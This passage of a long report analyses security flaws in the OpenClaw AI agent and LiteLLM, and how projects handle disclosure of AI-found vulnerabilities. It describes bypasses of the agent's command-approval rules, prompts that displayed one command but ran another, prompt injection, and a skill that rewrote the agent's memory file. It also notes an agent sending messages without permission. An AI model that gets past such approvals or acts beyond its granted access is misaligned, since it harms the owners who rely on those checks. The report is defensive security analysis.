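They also argue that repairs to single parts can't reliably prevent this kind of attack. Such repairs did close this particular route, though, and the fix for the approval rules would probably have broken it on its own. The argument is stronger for routes that nobody has found yet. Red-teaming suits the search for these routes, since testers can pursue one goal, such as running a command from an unapproved account, through all the parts. A common boundary has its own risk, since one mistake there could affect every request.

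### One wrong assumption about commands

OpenClaw's command rules compared the text of a command with a list of permitted programs and options. OpenClaw could approve a command that looked harmless but did something else when it ran. On most computers, a program called the shell interprets the text before the command runs and can change where one instruction ends and the next begins. Some permitted programs exist to start other programs, and many accept the same option in more than one spelling.

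Each of these differences led to a separate bypass. Finders reported three of these bypasses separately, and the maintainers fixed them in separate changes between 22 and 24 February. One fix needed a new module because the original design could not handle that kind of program. Adding each new trick to a blocklist would have left the assumption in place, along with any variations nobody had reported.

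Li and colleagues describe similar faults in the prompt that asks the owner to approve a command. The software could display one version of the command and run another. If the owner chose "allow always", it could save the approval for the outer program but not the specific command inside it, and an attacker could later replace that command.

Suwansathit and colleagues suggest passing the program and its options directly to the operating system, so that no shell reinterprets them. This would remove a large source of error but wouldn't stop a permitted program from starting a forbidden one, so the command rules would still have to account for what each permitted program can do.

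### User reports and an automated scan

Advisories describe flaws that somebody reported and the project accepted. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) looked for other kinds of trouble in more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026 and 358 GitHub issues with a security label. Two language models picked out 1,218 of the posts, and the researchers read those and kept 162. They also kept 180 of the issues. Their October paper, *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* identifies 521 weaknesses of 59 types in this material, of which 35 percent concerned access, 18 percent exposed data and 17 percent injection.

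The Reddit posts include problems that would rarely appear in an advisory. One user said the agent began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Another said it got stuck repeating a task overnight and used about two million tokens, the units of text that model suppliers charge for. No attacker was involved in either case. Of the 543 suggestions in the comments, the most common, at 27 percent, was to give the agent less access.

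These are reports of problems, and Akhond and colleagues did not confirm that anyone could exploit them. They may also have missed many relevant posts. They checked 200 of the posts that both language models had rejected and found none relevant, but a miss rate of about 1.5 percent could still produce that result. At that rate, about 360 of the roughly 24,000 rejected posts would be relevant, more than twice as many as they kept. They acknowledge that their counts are lower bounds.

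In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report scanning OpenClaw with an automated tool that some of them had helped develop. The scan produced 680 findings, of which automatic sorting classed 615, or 90 percent, as likely false positives. Most of those concerned the extensive privileges that OpenClaw deliberately grants to extensions. Of the remaining 65, the paper lists 31 as confirmed and 34 as needing human review. It doesn't explain who or what confirmed the 31.

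All 65 findings concerned either exposed credentials (58) or unsafe ways of running code (7). None concerned whether a person or program has permission to do something, the issue that dominated the advisories. A scanner can detect a password stored in a file, but it can't easily detect that a display name is poor evidence of identity, because the code that compares the two names works correctly. The scanner may also have examined much of OpenClaw only lightly, since OpenClaw is written in TypeScript and Nian and colleagues describe the scanner's tracking of unsafe input as a feature for Python code. They cite a September 2026 version of OpenClaw, by which time the maintainers had repaired hundreds of flaws, so the 65 findings and the 470 advisories don't describe the same code.

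| Method | What it could detect | What it could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 470 advisories and their repairs | The same mistake in several parts, and flaws that combine | Flaws nobody reported, unsafe installations and most malicious skills |
| Reading 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues | Trouble in everyday use, including costs and accidents | Whether an attacker could exploit the problem, and anything users never noticed |
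| Scanning the code automatically | Suspicious patterns anywhere the tool can read | Wrong decisions about whom to trust, in code that works as its author intended |

Nian and colleagues found one skill that instructed the agent to change the file storing its long-term memory, which could influence its behaviour in later sessions. Another skill downloaded a script from the internet and ran it immediately. Examining only OpenClaw's main program would not have revealed either.

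### AISLE's share of the advisories

AISLE sells an automated system that finds and repairs vulnerabilities, and its co-founder, Stanislav Fort, wrote its account of the OpenClaw work. He credits the company with 15 of the 73 advisories published by mid-February, of which one was rated Critical, nine High and five Moderate. The Critical flaw, scored 9.4, was in a voice-call extension and let an anonymous caller get past the list of approved numbers and reach the agent.

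Fort points out that most of the 15 flaws affected decisions about who could use the agent. This agrees with the Texas A&M analysis, which makes it more credible than AISLE's account alone would. The finding also suggests that some AI-based tools can detect the kind of permission errors that the scan by Nian and colleagues didn't report.

The claim to first place is much less informative. It reflects a period of roughly two weeks, and the same 15 advisories would make up only 3 percent of the April total. AISLE had reported more flaws by then, so its share in April may have been higher. The company chose both the date and the measure, and used the article to praise its system and invite readers to buy it. Fort also calls the system autonomous, but credits three people at AISLE as reporters or analysts without explaining how much of the work they did. Cohere, a company that develops AI models,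 bought AISLE in November 2026.

### Conflicting counts of exposed installations

The gateway should normally accept connections only from the owner's machine or a private network. Counts of installations reachable from the public internet vary widely.

| When | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026, under the name Clawdbot | More than 900 | Exposed gateways, according to a Reddit post that Akhond and colleagues quote |
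| Mid-February | More than 42,000 | Exposed installations, 93 percent of them open to attack through default settings, according to Fort |
| Late March | More than 500,000 | Installations facing the internet, according to Li and colleagues |
| Late March | More than 30,000 | Exposed installations with material security risks, from the same paper |
| Late March | More than 15,000 | Installations that attackers could take over by known methods, from the same paper |

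Rapid growth could explain much of the rise from 900 to 500,000, but not why 93 percent of exposed installations were open to attack in February and only about 3 percent in March. Some owners had presumably updated or switched to pairing. The definitions also differ. An installation can have a dangerous setting without being open to a known takeover method, and a gateway can face the internet but still require a valid token.

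The figure of 500,000 warrants particular caution. Li and colleagues give OpenClaw just over three million monthly users in late April, so 500,000 would mean about one installation exposed to the internet for every six users. That seems high for a program meant to accept only local connections, although some people run several copies. Fort attributes his figures to unnamed researchers. Tens of thousands of installations were probably at serious risk in February and March, but the evidence doesn't support a precise total or a trend.

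### LiteLLM and stored credentials

Permission errors do more damage in software that holds other people's API keys. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway to model suppliers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It holds a company's API keys for their services and controls which employees and programs may use them.

On 13 October 2026 the security company Check Point described two flaws in the gateway. Infosecurity Magazine reports that one of them, CVE-2026-35029, was a missing permission check. Anyone with an account, even a limited one, could change the gateway's settings while it was running and then take over the whole system. The other, CVE-2026-59823, let an attacker obtain the suppliers' keys by redirecting the gateway's outgoing requests.

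Neither flaw depended on how a model behaves. A missing check in LiteLLM could give a junior employee, or someone who had stolen that employee's password, the keys to every AI service the company pays for. The same mistake in a chat program that stores nothing valuable might let one user change another's settings. The danger to an operator therefore depends partly on which credentials its copy holds.

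Check Point reported both flaws privately, and LiteLLM fixed them in version 1.83.9. That version was probably available well before the details became public, since the version numbers had passed 1.100 by late October. Check Point advised operators to update, remove unneeded accounts and replace the stored keys if an intruder might have had access. It also advised them to test whether the limits on restricted accounts worked, which takes little effort and which a small project could do before each release.

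On 21 October someone published LiteLLM 1.107.0, containing a program that steals credentials, to PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages. AISLE says its system detected the program within three minutes. An operator who installed the newest version could have lost the same keys that the October fixes protected.

### Which reports became advisories

The 470 advisories in the Texas A&M count are a minority of the reports OpenClaw received. Steinberger said in his spring 2026 talk *State of the Claw* that the project had received 1,142 reports and published about 469 of them. By 30 April, it had received 1,309, published 535 and closed 746 as invalid, according to OpenClaw's post *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*. The maintainers rejected 95 of the 109 reports marked critical.

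Many rejected reports described the agent running commands or plugins running code, which is intended behavior. The project's SECURITY.md file now states that OpenClaw serves one trusted person per agent, and that anyone else who can instruct the agent shares its access. Maintainers use this statement to decide whether a report describes a broken security rule. The file also treats prompt injection as out of scope unless it gets past a security boundary, so the low number of advisories about text the model reads is weak evidence that the model is hard to manipulate.

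The maintainers made these decisions about their own software. As with Ray, a project can reject a report by declaring the behaviour intentional. Steinberger also argued that a privilege flaw with the maximum severity score mattered little in practice, because it depended on devices with reduced permissions, which hardly anyone used. That may be right for most users, but the few who had restricted a device were relying on the protection that failed.

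*Agents of Chaos*, a paper from February 2026, reports that twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. OpenClaw objected that the researchers had switched off safeguards, given the agents administrator rights, and then presented the results as what ordinary users would get. If so, the objection is fair, but ordinary users loosen the settings too. Li and colleagues cite a Microsoft assessment that most people let the agent run approved types of command without asking again. A useful test would cover both the default settings and the ones people commonly choose, and report the results separately.

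### What a high advisory count measures

flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw is Cooked* (2026), a post on a personal blog, counts 433 published CVE records in five months, or more than two and a half a day, and takes this as proof of terrible software. OpenClaw's maintainers attribute the volume largely to attention. Their post calls the program the most closely watched AI agent project in the world and says that "every CVE against OpenClaw is a career trophy". Vincent Koc, now the foundation's chief architect, told GitHub that he had turned to security work to get Steinberger's attention. An account called vincentkoc came second to AISLE in Fort's table, with nine advisories.

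Both explanations have good support, but they account for different things. The kinds of flaw show weak design, regardless of how many people were looking. Multiple channels trusted names that could be changed, nothing checked the container settings, and the command rules relied on an assumption that failed in several independent ways. The number of flaws is much harder to interpret, because nobody has recorded how many hours people spent searching. Li and colleagues suggest that a burst of disclosures in March may reflect greater scrutiny as much as any failure of governance.

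The number of advisories also depends on how developers organise code. If all the channels had used one shared function to check identity, the thirteen advisories about names might have been one, with the same danger to users. Counting root causes would avoid this problem, but someone would have to read the fixes to find them, as the Texas A&M researchers did.

OpenClaw also says that reports declined as its maintainers strengthened the program, but the decline may instead be due to finders leaving, as they left the older HackerOne bounty programmes.

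The overlap between finders is a better indicator of how many flaws remain undiscovered. When people search the same program independently and keep finding the same flaws, they have probably found most of the flaws their methods can detect. In mid-February Fort counted only 75 credits for 73 advisories, so finders had rarely reported the same flaw. This suggested that many flaws were still undiscovered, and 397 more advisories followed in the next two months. Some of those must have concerned newer code, and maintainers may have closed duplicate reports without giving credit, which would understate the overlap. A project that recorded duplicate reports could measure the overlap properly.

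## Keeping flaws secret when AI tools find them quickly, 2026

Coordinated disclosure assumes that discoveries are rare enough that nobody else is likely to find a reported flaw before the maintainer fixes it, as Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, a survey of AI bug finding. In 2026 many maintainers began to doubt this assumption. Duplicate reports of a flaw suggest that an attacker could find it too, which weakens the case for an embargo, because an embargo protects users only while no attacker knows about the flaw.

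### The chance of a second finder

Suppose that other people, working independently, find a given flaw at a steady average rate of r per month. In a short interval h, the chance that somebody finds it is about rh, so the chance that nobody does is 1 − rh. An embargo of T months contains T/h such intervals, and the chance that nobody finds the flaw in any of them is (1 − rh)^(T/h). As h shrinks towards zero, this approaches e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one other finder during the embargo is therefore:

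P = 1 − e^(−rT)

The table uses two invented rates. At r = 0.02, somebody finds the flaw every 50 months on average, and at r = 0.5, every two months.

| Length of embargo | r = 0.02 a month | r = 0.5 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.5% | 11% |
| 1 month | 2% | 39% |
| 3 months | 6% | 78% |

Cutting the embargo from three months to one lowers the risk by nearly 40 percentage points at the higher rate and by about 4 points at the lower rate. The smaller reduction may not justify rushing a repair.

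However, people who use the same model don't search independently, because it tends to find the same mistakes whoever runs it. The release of a new model may therefore lead many people to a flaw within days and few afterwards. A 45-day embargo is then hardly safer than a 90-day one, because most of the others who find the flaw do so in the first week.

Flaws also differ in how easy they are to find. If a current model easily finds one flaw in five (r = 2) and struggles with the other four (r = 0.02), other people will find nearly all the easy flaws and about 6 percent of the hard ones within three months. The average chance of a second finder is therefore 25 percent. Putting the average rate, about 0.42, into the formula gives 71 percent, which is far too high. A maintainer should therefore worry less about the average than about whether the particular flaw was easy to find. The finder can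 help by saying which tool they used and how long the search took.

Bachmeyer (2026), writing on oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software, pointed out that a well-meaning second finder sends a duplicate report, while a hostile one attacks users during the embargo. If a fraction q of finders is hostile, the chance that at least one hostile person finds the flaw is 1 − e^(−qrT). With one finder in ten hostile, the 78 percent in the table falls to 14 percent. Nobody knows q, since attackers don't report what they find.

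Even a high risk of rediscovery doesn't by itself justify publishing at once, because publishing reveals the flaw to every attacker. Under the same assumptions (r = 0.5, one finder in ten hostile), a hostile finder would know about the flaw for an average of T − (1 − e^(−qrT))/(qr), or about six and a half days of a three-month embargo. Immediate publication would shorten that exposure only if it led to a fix in less than a week, and many more attackers would know about the flaw in the meantime. If every finder were hostile, the average would be about 44 days, and immediate publication would look much better.

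### Old and new estimates

Rediscovery seems to have been rare before AI tools became good at finding flaws. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people find about 5.7 percent of privately held zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws with no fix available) each year. That corresponds to r = 0.005 a month, or a 1.5 percent chance over three months. The holders probably favoured flaws that were hard to find, so the rate for ordinary flaws may have been higher.

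The newer figures are higher but much rougher. Christopher Robinson, who co-wrote the open-source foundations' guide, is also chief technology officer of Akrites, a Linux Foundation programme that coordinates AI-assisted reports. He told Infosecurity Magazine that Akrites had received thousands of reports in its first two months and that an estimated 30 percent were duplicates.

This share implies a rate if reports arrive at random and every flaw is equally easy to find. With an average of m reports per flaw, the share of duplicates is 1 − (1 − e^(−m))/m, which equals 30 percent when m is about 0.76. Over two months, that makes r about 0.38 a month and gives a 68 percent chance of a second finder within three months. Flaws are certainly not equally easy to find, and if duplicates were concentrated among the easy ones, most flaws would have a lower chance of being found again. The calculation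 also covers only people who report to Akrites, most of whom are presumably friendly.

Attack records don't yet show a matching change. Lbath and colleagues compared a decade of public vulnerability records and found that disclosures more than doubled in 2026, but the time from disclosure to attack had not noticeably changed. If attackers were regularly finding embargoed flaws, more attacks should begin before disclosure or very soon after it. The paper is a preprint, and attacks often take a long time to come to light, so the finding is only mildly reassuring.

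### More reports than maintainers can fix

The team behind OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, told Infosecurity Magazine in August 2026 that the security reports and enquiries it received by mail had risen from around nine a month to roughly 70. In May, Linus Torvalds had called the Linux kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. The lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, said the project's rate of security reports had doubled in a year, according to the Atlantic Council.

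Worthless AI-written reports were an older problem and had led some projects to close their bug bounties. Robinson says maintainers began receiving large numbers of valid reports in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. Valid reports can take more time than worthless ones because someone has to fix the flaws.

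Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws it has found in open-source software with its own models. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the figures for 22 May, and the Atlantic Council repeated them in June. Anthropic (2026) has since updated the figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Vulnerabilities reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
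| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Remainder | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 vulnerabilities a day and learned of about three patches a day. The number of unpatched flaws tripled, even though the share that had been patched doubled.

Some of the remaining reports may not need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without a check by an outside security firm, and warns that these may contain false positives. Outside firms confirmed 94 percent of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, but that figure includes bugs that had already been reported or that maintainers were unlikely to fix. Many reports were also recent, so maintainers had had little time to act on them. Even so, maintainers had acknowledged only 71 percent of the reports by November. Anthropic had 37,966 candidate findings, and says human review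 is what limits how many it can send.

A fixed disclosure deadline works badly if most flaws are still unpatched when it arrives. The finder then has to either publish flaws that users can't yet fix or keep thousands of flaws secret for longer while other people may be finding them.

### The debate on oss-security

Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, started the argument on 28 April 2026 with *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. He wrote that he was tempted to assume that others could trivially find any flaw a language model had found, and to give up on embargoes for such flaws. He also worried that companies might train their models on users' prompts, so a maintainer who asked a chatbot for help with an embargoed fix could reveal the flaw to its other users.

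The next day, Stanley said that his projects already limited embargoes to 90 days, but that handling so many reports in private led to accidents that revealed flaws early. Developers were using public AI services to keep up, even for embargoed flaws. He said that opening reports immediately would let a much larger group help fix the flaws.

He also passed on his colleagues' arguments for keeping embargoes. Under some commercial contracts, the model won't learn from a customer's prompts. New information takes about six months to reach a public model, which is longer than the embargo lasts. Searching with these models is also slow and expensive, so a flaw that one person has found isn't necessarily easy for someone else to find.

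The contracts and the six-month delay address only the fear that a model will learn the secret from a maintainer's prompts. Two people can still find the same flaw on the same day with a model that has never seen it. The argument about cost is more relevant, though it is weakening for popular software. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found a flaw in the Firefox browser in twenty minutes. A criminal would pay for a flaw in a browser that millions of people use, but might not bother searching a chat interface with 300 users. So flaws in a small project may rarely be rediscovered because few people are looking for them, at least until the project becomes popular.

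In May, an account for a company called ROI AI argued on the list that private reports let maintainers work at their own speed, while publicity adds pressure and helps attackers. It said it had seen little evidence of duplicate reports, since it had sent one project about a dozen reports and nobody had rejected any as duplicates. Bachmeyer answered that many maintainers no longer reply to bad AI-written reports, so the lack of rejections is weak evidence. He added that secrecy can delay a repair, and that a duplicate report is a reason to drop the embargo and hurry. This last suggestion seems the most useful in the debate, because it depends on evidence about the particular flaw rather than a guess about AI tools in general.

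After Akrites was announced, Jonathan Corbet, a long-standing kernel developer and journalist, went further, writing that flaws language models discover "are not secret" and that treating them as secret might slow the fixes. One reply objected that access to a strong model would no longer be enough to find more flaws once people had dealt with the easy ones. Both could be right at different times. Early in a project's life, when nobody has run the current tools on its code, much of what a finder reports will be easy for others to find.

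### The Linux kernel's rule

On 6 May 2026 Torvalds proposed that the kernel project treat any security bug found by AI as public. Willy Tarreau, who was rewriting the project's instructions for reporting security bugs, agreed that this would help the security team a lot (Tarreau, 2026). The new instructions came with Linux 7.1, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*.

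The Linux kernel project's document *Security bugs* states that anyone who used AI assistance to identify a bug "must treat it as public". The reason given is that, in the security team's experience, several researchers find such bugs at the same time, often on the same day. The finder should not publish a reproducer (a proof of concept), but should mention that one exists so that maintainers can ask for it privately. Anyone unsure whether a bug counts as a security bug should report it privately.

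For bugs that aren't public, the kernel team prefers to release a fix as soon as one is ready. It will wait up to 7 days if the reporter or an affected party asks, or 14 in exceptional cases. These periods start when a robust fix exists and the release process begins, whereas most disclosure deadlines start with the first report. A kernel bug that takes two months to fix can therefore stay private for more than two months.

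The rule suits clustered discovery, where others find the same bug almost immediately and a shorter embargo wouldn't help. But it is so broad that it treats a bug anyone could find with a quick scan the same as one that took an expert three weeks with occasional help from a model. Withholding the reproducer also offers limited protection because, according to the same document, AI tools can often write one.

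According to its documentation, the kernel handles most bugs in the open partly because many experienced developers can respond to a public report, while a small closed group is more likely to overlook a legitimate use or test the fix badly. A project with only two people who can fix a flaw gets much less help from publishing it.

### From public fix to installed fix

A fix protects only the people who install it. Verizon's 2026 data breach report, as cited in GitLab's *What CISA’s new cyber strategy means for how you ship software*, put the median time to fully patch a vulnerability that attackers were already exploiting at 43 days, up from 32. Organisations had fully patched only 26 percent of these vulnerabilities. Lbath and colleagues cite earlier research finding that patches for programs on office computers could take more than six months to reach 90 percent of machines.

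During this gap, attackers can work from the public fix. The Atlantic Council reports that Anthropic's security team used Mythos Preview to turn recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel into working attacks within hours, at around $2,000 each. If criminals could do this routinely, most organisations would still be vulnerable a month after an attack became available.

Attackers don't seem to be routinely using AI to exploit disclosed flaws faster yet, given that Lbath and colleagues found no clear change in the time from disclosure to attack. Jay Gazlay of CISA said in October that attackers were still getting into important systems with familiar tools, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. Access to the strongest models was restricted for part of the year, which may have given defenders more time. Experts cited in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook*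 (2026) expected a gap over the next two to three years between attackers starting to automate and defenders seeing the benefits.

The delay between a fix's release and users' updates limits how much a shorter embargo can achieve. Suppose a project repairs a flaw in 20 days instead of 80, but its users take 43 days to update in both cases. Total exposure falls from 123 days to 63, but the last 43 days, when attackers can read the fix, are no shorter. They may get longer if the project releases in such a hurry that hosting companies and Linux distributions have no time to prepare their own updates. Easier updates or an update notice inside the program would help users whether or not the project keeps its embargoes.

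### How the largest finders disclose

Companies whose models find thousands of flaws strongly influence how long those flaws stay private. The table compares OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) with Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time before publication | No fixed limit; usually waits for the maintainer's consent | 90 days for reports sent before 2027. From 1 January 2027, 30 days for Critical and High flaws and 45 days for others, or until a patch if sooner |
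| Extra time | Not specified | Up to 14 days if the maintainer is making progress |
| Flaws under attack | May publish without consent | 7 days, with a possible 7 more |
| No reply | May publish or inform an outside body | Goes to a coordinator after 15 days, then publishes at the deadline |
| After a patch | No set waiting period | Usually 30 days before full technical details |
| Large numbers of reports | No stated limit | Tries to agree a pace with the maintainer first |

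OpenAI's approach gives a slow project more time but less certainty, because the company may publish if it decides that the maintainer has not acted with appropriate diligence. Anthropic's dates are easier to plan around, but its new deadline for a severe flaw is a third of the old one, and November's figures give little reason to think that most maintainers can meet it. The 30-day wait after a patch is also shorter than Verizon's 43-day median, and it delays only the explanation, not the fix.

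Both companies promise human review. Under Anthropic's policy, a human security researcher confirms findings before a report goes out, but only "generally". More than 60 percent of its reports up to November bypassed the outside firms. Some maintainers asked for unchecked findings, and Anthropic's own staff may have reviewed other reports. A maintainer who receives a report can reasonably ask who reproduced the flaw.

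Anthropic also publishes a ledger with a hash of each finding, a short code calculated from the text. Nobody can work out the text from the code, but changing the text changes the code, so when Anthropic later publishes the details, outsiders can check that it hasn't altered them. They still have to trust the company's own records for the dates.

Anthropic at first required the organisations testing Mythos to keep any flaws they found confidential. Anthropic changed this after critics said the rule left smaller organisations exposed, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. Testers may now share their findings with others if they follow responsible disclosure practices.

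### Akrites and Gold Eagle

Two large programmes began in the summer of 2026 to sort these reports before they reach maintainers. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites on 25 June. Each member company pays fees and lends it one to ten engineers. Its response team tests each report, merges duplicates, submits a patch to the project and keeps to the embargo in the project's own policy. Anyone who asks Akrites for help must supply a patch with the report.

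That requirement could save small projects a lot of work, but Akrites was still at an early stage when Robinson spoke to Infosecurity Magazine. He expected its platform to begin taking automated reports in September and said it could eventually produce dozens to hundreds of patches a day. He gave no count of patches that projects had accepted. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck told the magazine that the real proof would be public evidence of disclosures.

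Akrites also ranks reports by lists that its members define, so a small AI project that no member uses may wait a long time. Some developers fear too much attention instead. Wheeler (2026) quotes Eli Schwartz, who had heard a rumour that Akrites would name itself "maintainer of last resort" for projects that were slow to fix their software. The worry is understandable because an active maintainer might disagree about what counts as slow, though a patch from outsiders would help users of an abandoned program.

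Athena, a coalition led by the security company Chainguard, patches flaws privately and gives its members the repaired versions before disclosure. Everyone else depends on the coalition to pass on the fixes promptly. Chainguard says Athena had processed more than 40,000 vulnerabilities by early July.

Gold Eagle is the US government's clearinghouse for AI-discovered vulnerabilities. It launched on 14 July, after an executive order of 2 June, according to Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. Anyone can submit a report, even anonymously, through VINCE, Carnegie Mellon University's coordination platform. CISA and the US Treasury have since released software that checks incoming reports and removes duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*.

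The White House promised patching at unprecedented speed and scale. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises overblown, though they thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. On 28 October, Gazlay said Gold Eagle was still preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases. By then, it had visibly delivered only a way to submit and sort reports. Gazlay also said most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored", so the number of reports Gold Eagle closes may matter as much as the number of flaws it helps to fix.

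### What a project with two maintainers can do

Two volunteers with five spare hours a week each have about 43 hours a month between them. Aniszczyk and colleagues estimate that a report takes one to eight hours, so the two could review between 5 and 43 reports a month, with no time left for repairs. They could not keep up with the 70 a month that OpenSSL receives.

Maintainers with few outside contributors should probably not copy the kernel's rule, because a public report would bring them little help and would alert attackers at once. A better default is to accept every report privately, aim for a fix within 30 days and shorten the embargo if the flaw looks easy to find. The clearest sign of this is a second report of the same flaw from someone unconnected with the first finder. In that case, the maintainers should publish a workaround within a day or two and release the fix as soon as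 it passes its tests. They can do the same if a finder used a widely available model and a simple prompt.

Maintainers can use SECURITY.md to ask finders to name their tool, say roughly how long the search took and include a tested fix. They can also state how many reports the project can handle each month. Anthropic says it tries to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending many findings, so a project that expects such reports should state its limit early. Maintainers should reply to each report within 15 days, even if they can't start work, because Anthropic's policy is to contact an outside coordinator after that.

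While a flaw is under embargo, the two maintainers should avoid pasting its details into a public AI service. A model running on their own computer removes this risk but may write a worse fix. They also need a third person who can publish a release and an advisory, since a 30-day deadline can easily fall while one maintainer is on holiday and the other is ill.

Running a widely available model on the code before each release would probably help more than any embargo rule, because maintainers can then fix the easily found flaws before the code reaches users. Flaws reported later should be harder to rediscover, so a 30-day embargo on them is more likely to hold.

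## How projects have recruited and vetted testers, 2020 to 2026

Small projects seldom have enough people with the time and skill to find the flaws that a routine AI scan misses. Bug bounties used to be a common way to attract such people, but in 2026 several well-known bounties for open-source software stopped paying or closed to new reports.

### Huntr's move to competitions

Huntr was the most important bounty platform for small AI projects. Adam Nygate founded it in 2020 to reward people who found flaws in open-source software of any kind. The security company Protect AI bought it and relaunched it in August 2023 for AI and machine-learning software only. Its first contest offered $50,000 and focused on Transformers, a widely used Hugging Face library. Small projects did not have to fund the rewards, but their maintainers still had to judge the reports.

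Palo Alto Networks bought huntr in July 2025. The platform later announced that it would stop accepting reports about open-source software on 30 June 2026 and lock any remaining reports a month later. In its new competitions, people attack an AI agent that the company has set up, and the best attempts win cash. Huntr said it made the change mainly to relieve maintainers of triage and because it could judge attacks and pay winners much faster on systems it controlled. It kept its programme for flaws in model file formats, at least for now.

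Competitions may attract good testers, but they will attack the company's agents rather than a newly released model server. Huntr also said that any report it had not processed by 31 July would stay private and earn nothing. Keeping these reports private protects users from sudden disclosure, but a flaw may remain if its finder doesn't contact the project directly.

### curl ends its bounty

curl isn't AI software, but its maintainers publish unusually detailed accounts of the reports they receive. Their bounty began in April 2019 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each. For years more than 15 percent of reports described a real vulnerability. From 2025 fewer than 5 percent did, and the bounty ended on 31 January 2026.

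Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, gave three reasons for ending the program in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). AI-written reports took a long time to disprove, human-written reports had also become worse, and many reporters argued for a high severity but rarely helped with a fix. He hoped that removing the rewards would give people less incentive to make things up.

Over the previous four quarters, reports to curl had risen sharply, while reports to other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly. If money alone attracted bad reports, those projects should have received more of them too. Stenberg suspected that money was a big part of the problem but said it was still unclear why curl was affected more than others.

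curl first moved its reports to GitHub, then returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. GitHub had sent full reports by email, offered no way to publish rejected ones and given the team nowhere to talk without the reporter. A small project that relies on GitHub's private reporting may run into the same problems.

The number of reports dropped only briefly after the bounty ended. By April they were arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. Their quality had also recovered. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a study of bug reports, cites curl's own figure of around 16 percent valid reports.

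It is unclear how much ending the bounty contributed to the drop in invented reports, because AI models were improving during the same months. In October Stenberg wrote, in a post on the same page as *curl on OSS-Scanner*, that invented reports had practically vanished since the spring, even though every recent report had involved AI to some extent. Dropping the rewards probably drove away some people who wanted quick money, and better models may account for much of the rest of the drop.

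Better reports also brought more work. In May curl was receiving more than one a day, and Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that he spent almost all his time on them. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that a release planned for 14 October was due to fix 22 vulnerabilities. The team accepted no vulnerability reports in July, and its members spent the month on other parts of the project or on holiday. Stenberg called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He knew of no harm to users but said it was too early to be certain.

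Since 26 October, curl has asked finders to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly and only more serious ones privately. More than 90 percent of submissions in recent years fell below high severity. Stenberg accepts that attackers will have slightly more time to exploit flaws, but hopes that outsiders will help to judge reports and check fixes. Like the Linux kernel's rule, this policy depends on having many contributors.

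### The Internet Bug Bounty and Google

The Internet Bug Bounty used pooled donations to pay people who reported flaws in open-source software, including curl and Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers. It paused in March 2026. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, HackerOne said that AI-assisted research had changed the balance between finding flaws and projects' capacity to fix them. By this account, even valid reports had become a problem, because paying for more of them would only lengthen the list of flaws waiting to be fixed.

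Node.js had used this fund to pay people who reported vulnerabilities since 2016. *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that the project had to stop paying because it is run by volunteers and has no budget of its own for rewards. It still accepts reports through HackerOne and says its response times will stay the same. Any small project that depends on one outside fund for its rewards runs a similar risk.

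Google launched a bounty for its own open-source projects in August 2022, with rewards from $100 to $31,337 (Paganini, 2022, *A new Google bug bounty program now covers Open Source projects*). In March 2026 it complained of AI-written reports containing invented ways to trigger a flaw, and began to require stronger proof for some tiers, such as a merged patch or a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service. The statement quoted in Briefly's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* asked only for better evidence, although that headline and others like it suggested a ban on AI.

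The new requirements did not solve the problem, and on 1 October Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through the programme because of a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", according to ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026).

| Programme | Stated reason | Latest announced position |
|---|---|---|
| Huntr | Relieve maintainers of triage; judge and pay faster | Open-source reports due to end on 30 June 2026; competitions and model-file reports continue |
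| curl | Poor reports and exhausted maintainers | No rewards; serious flaws go to HackerOne and others to public GitHub issues |
| Internet Bug Bounty | More findings than projects can fix | Paused since March 2026 |
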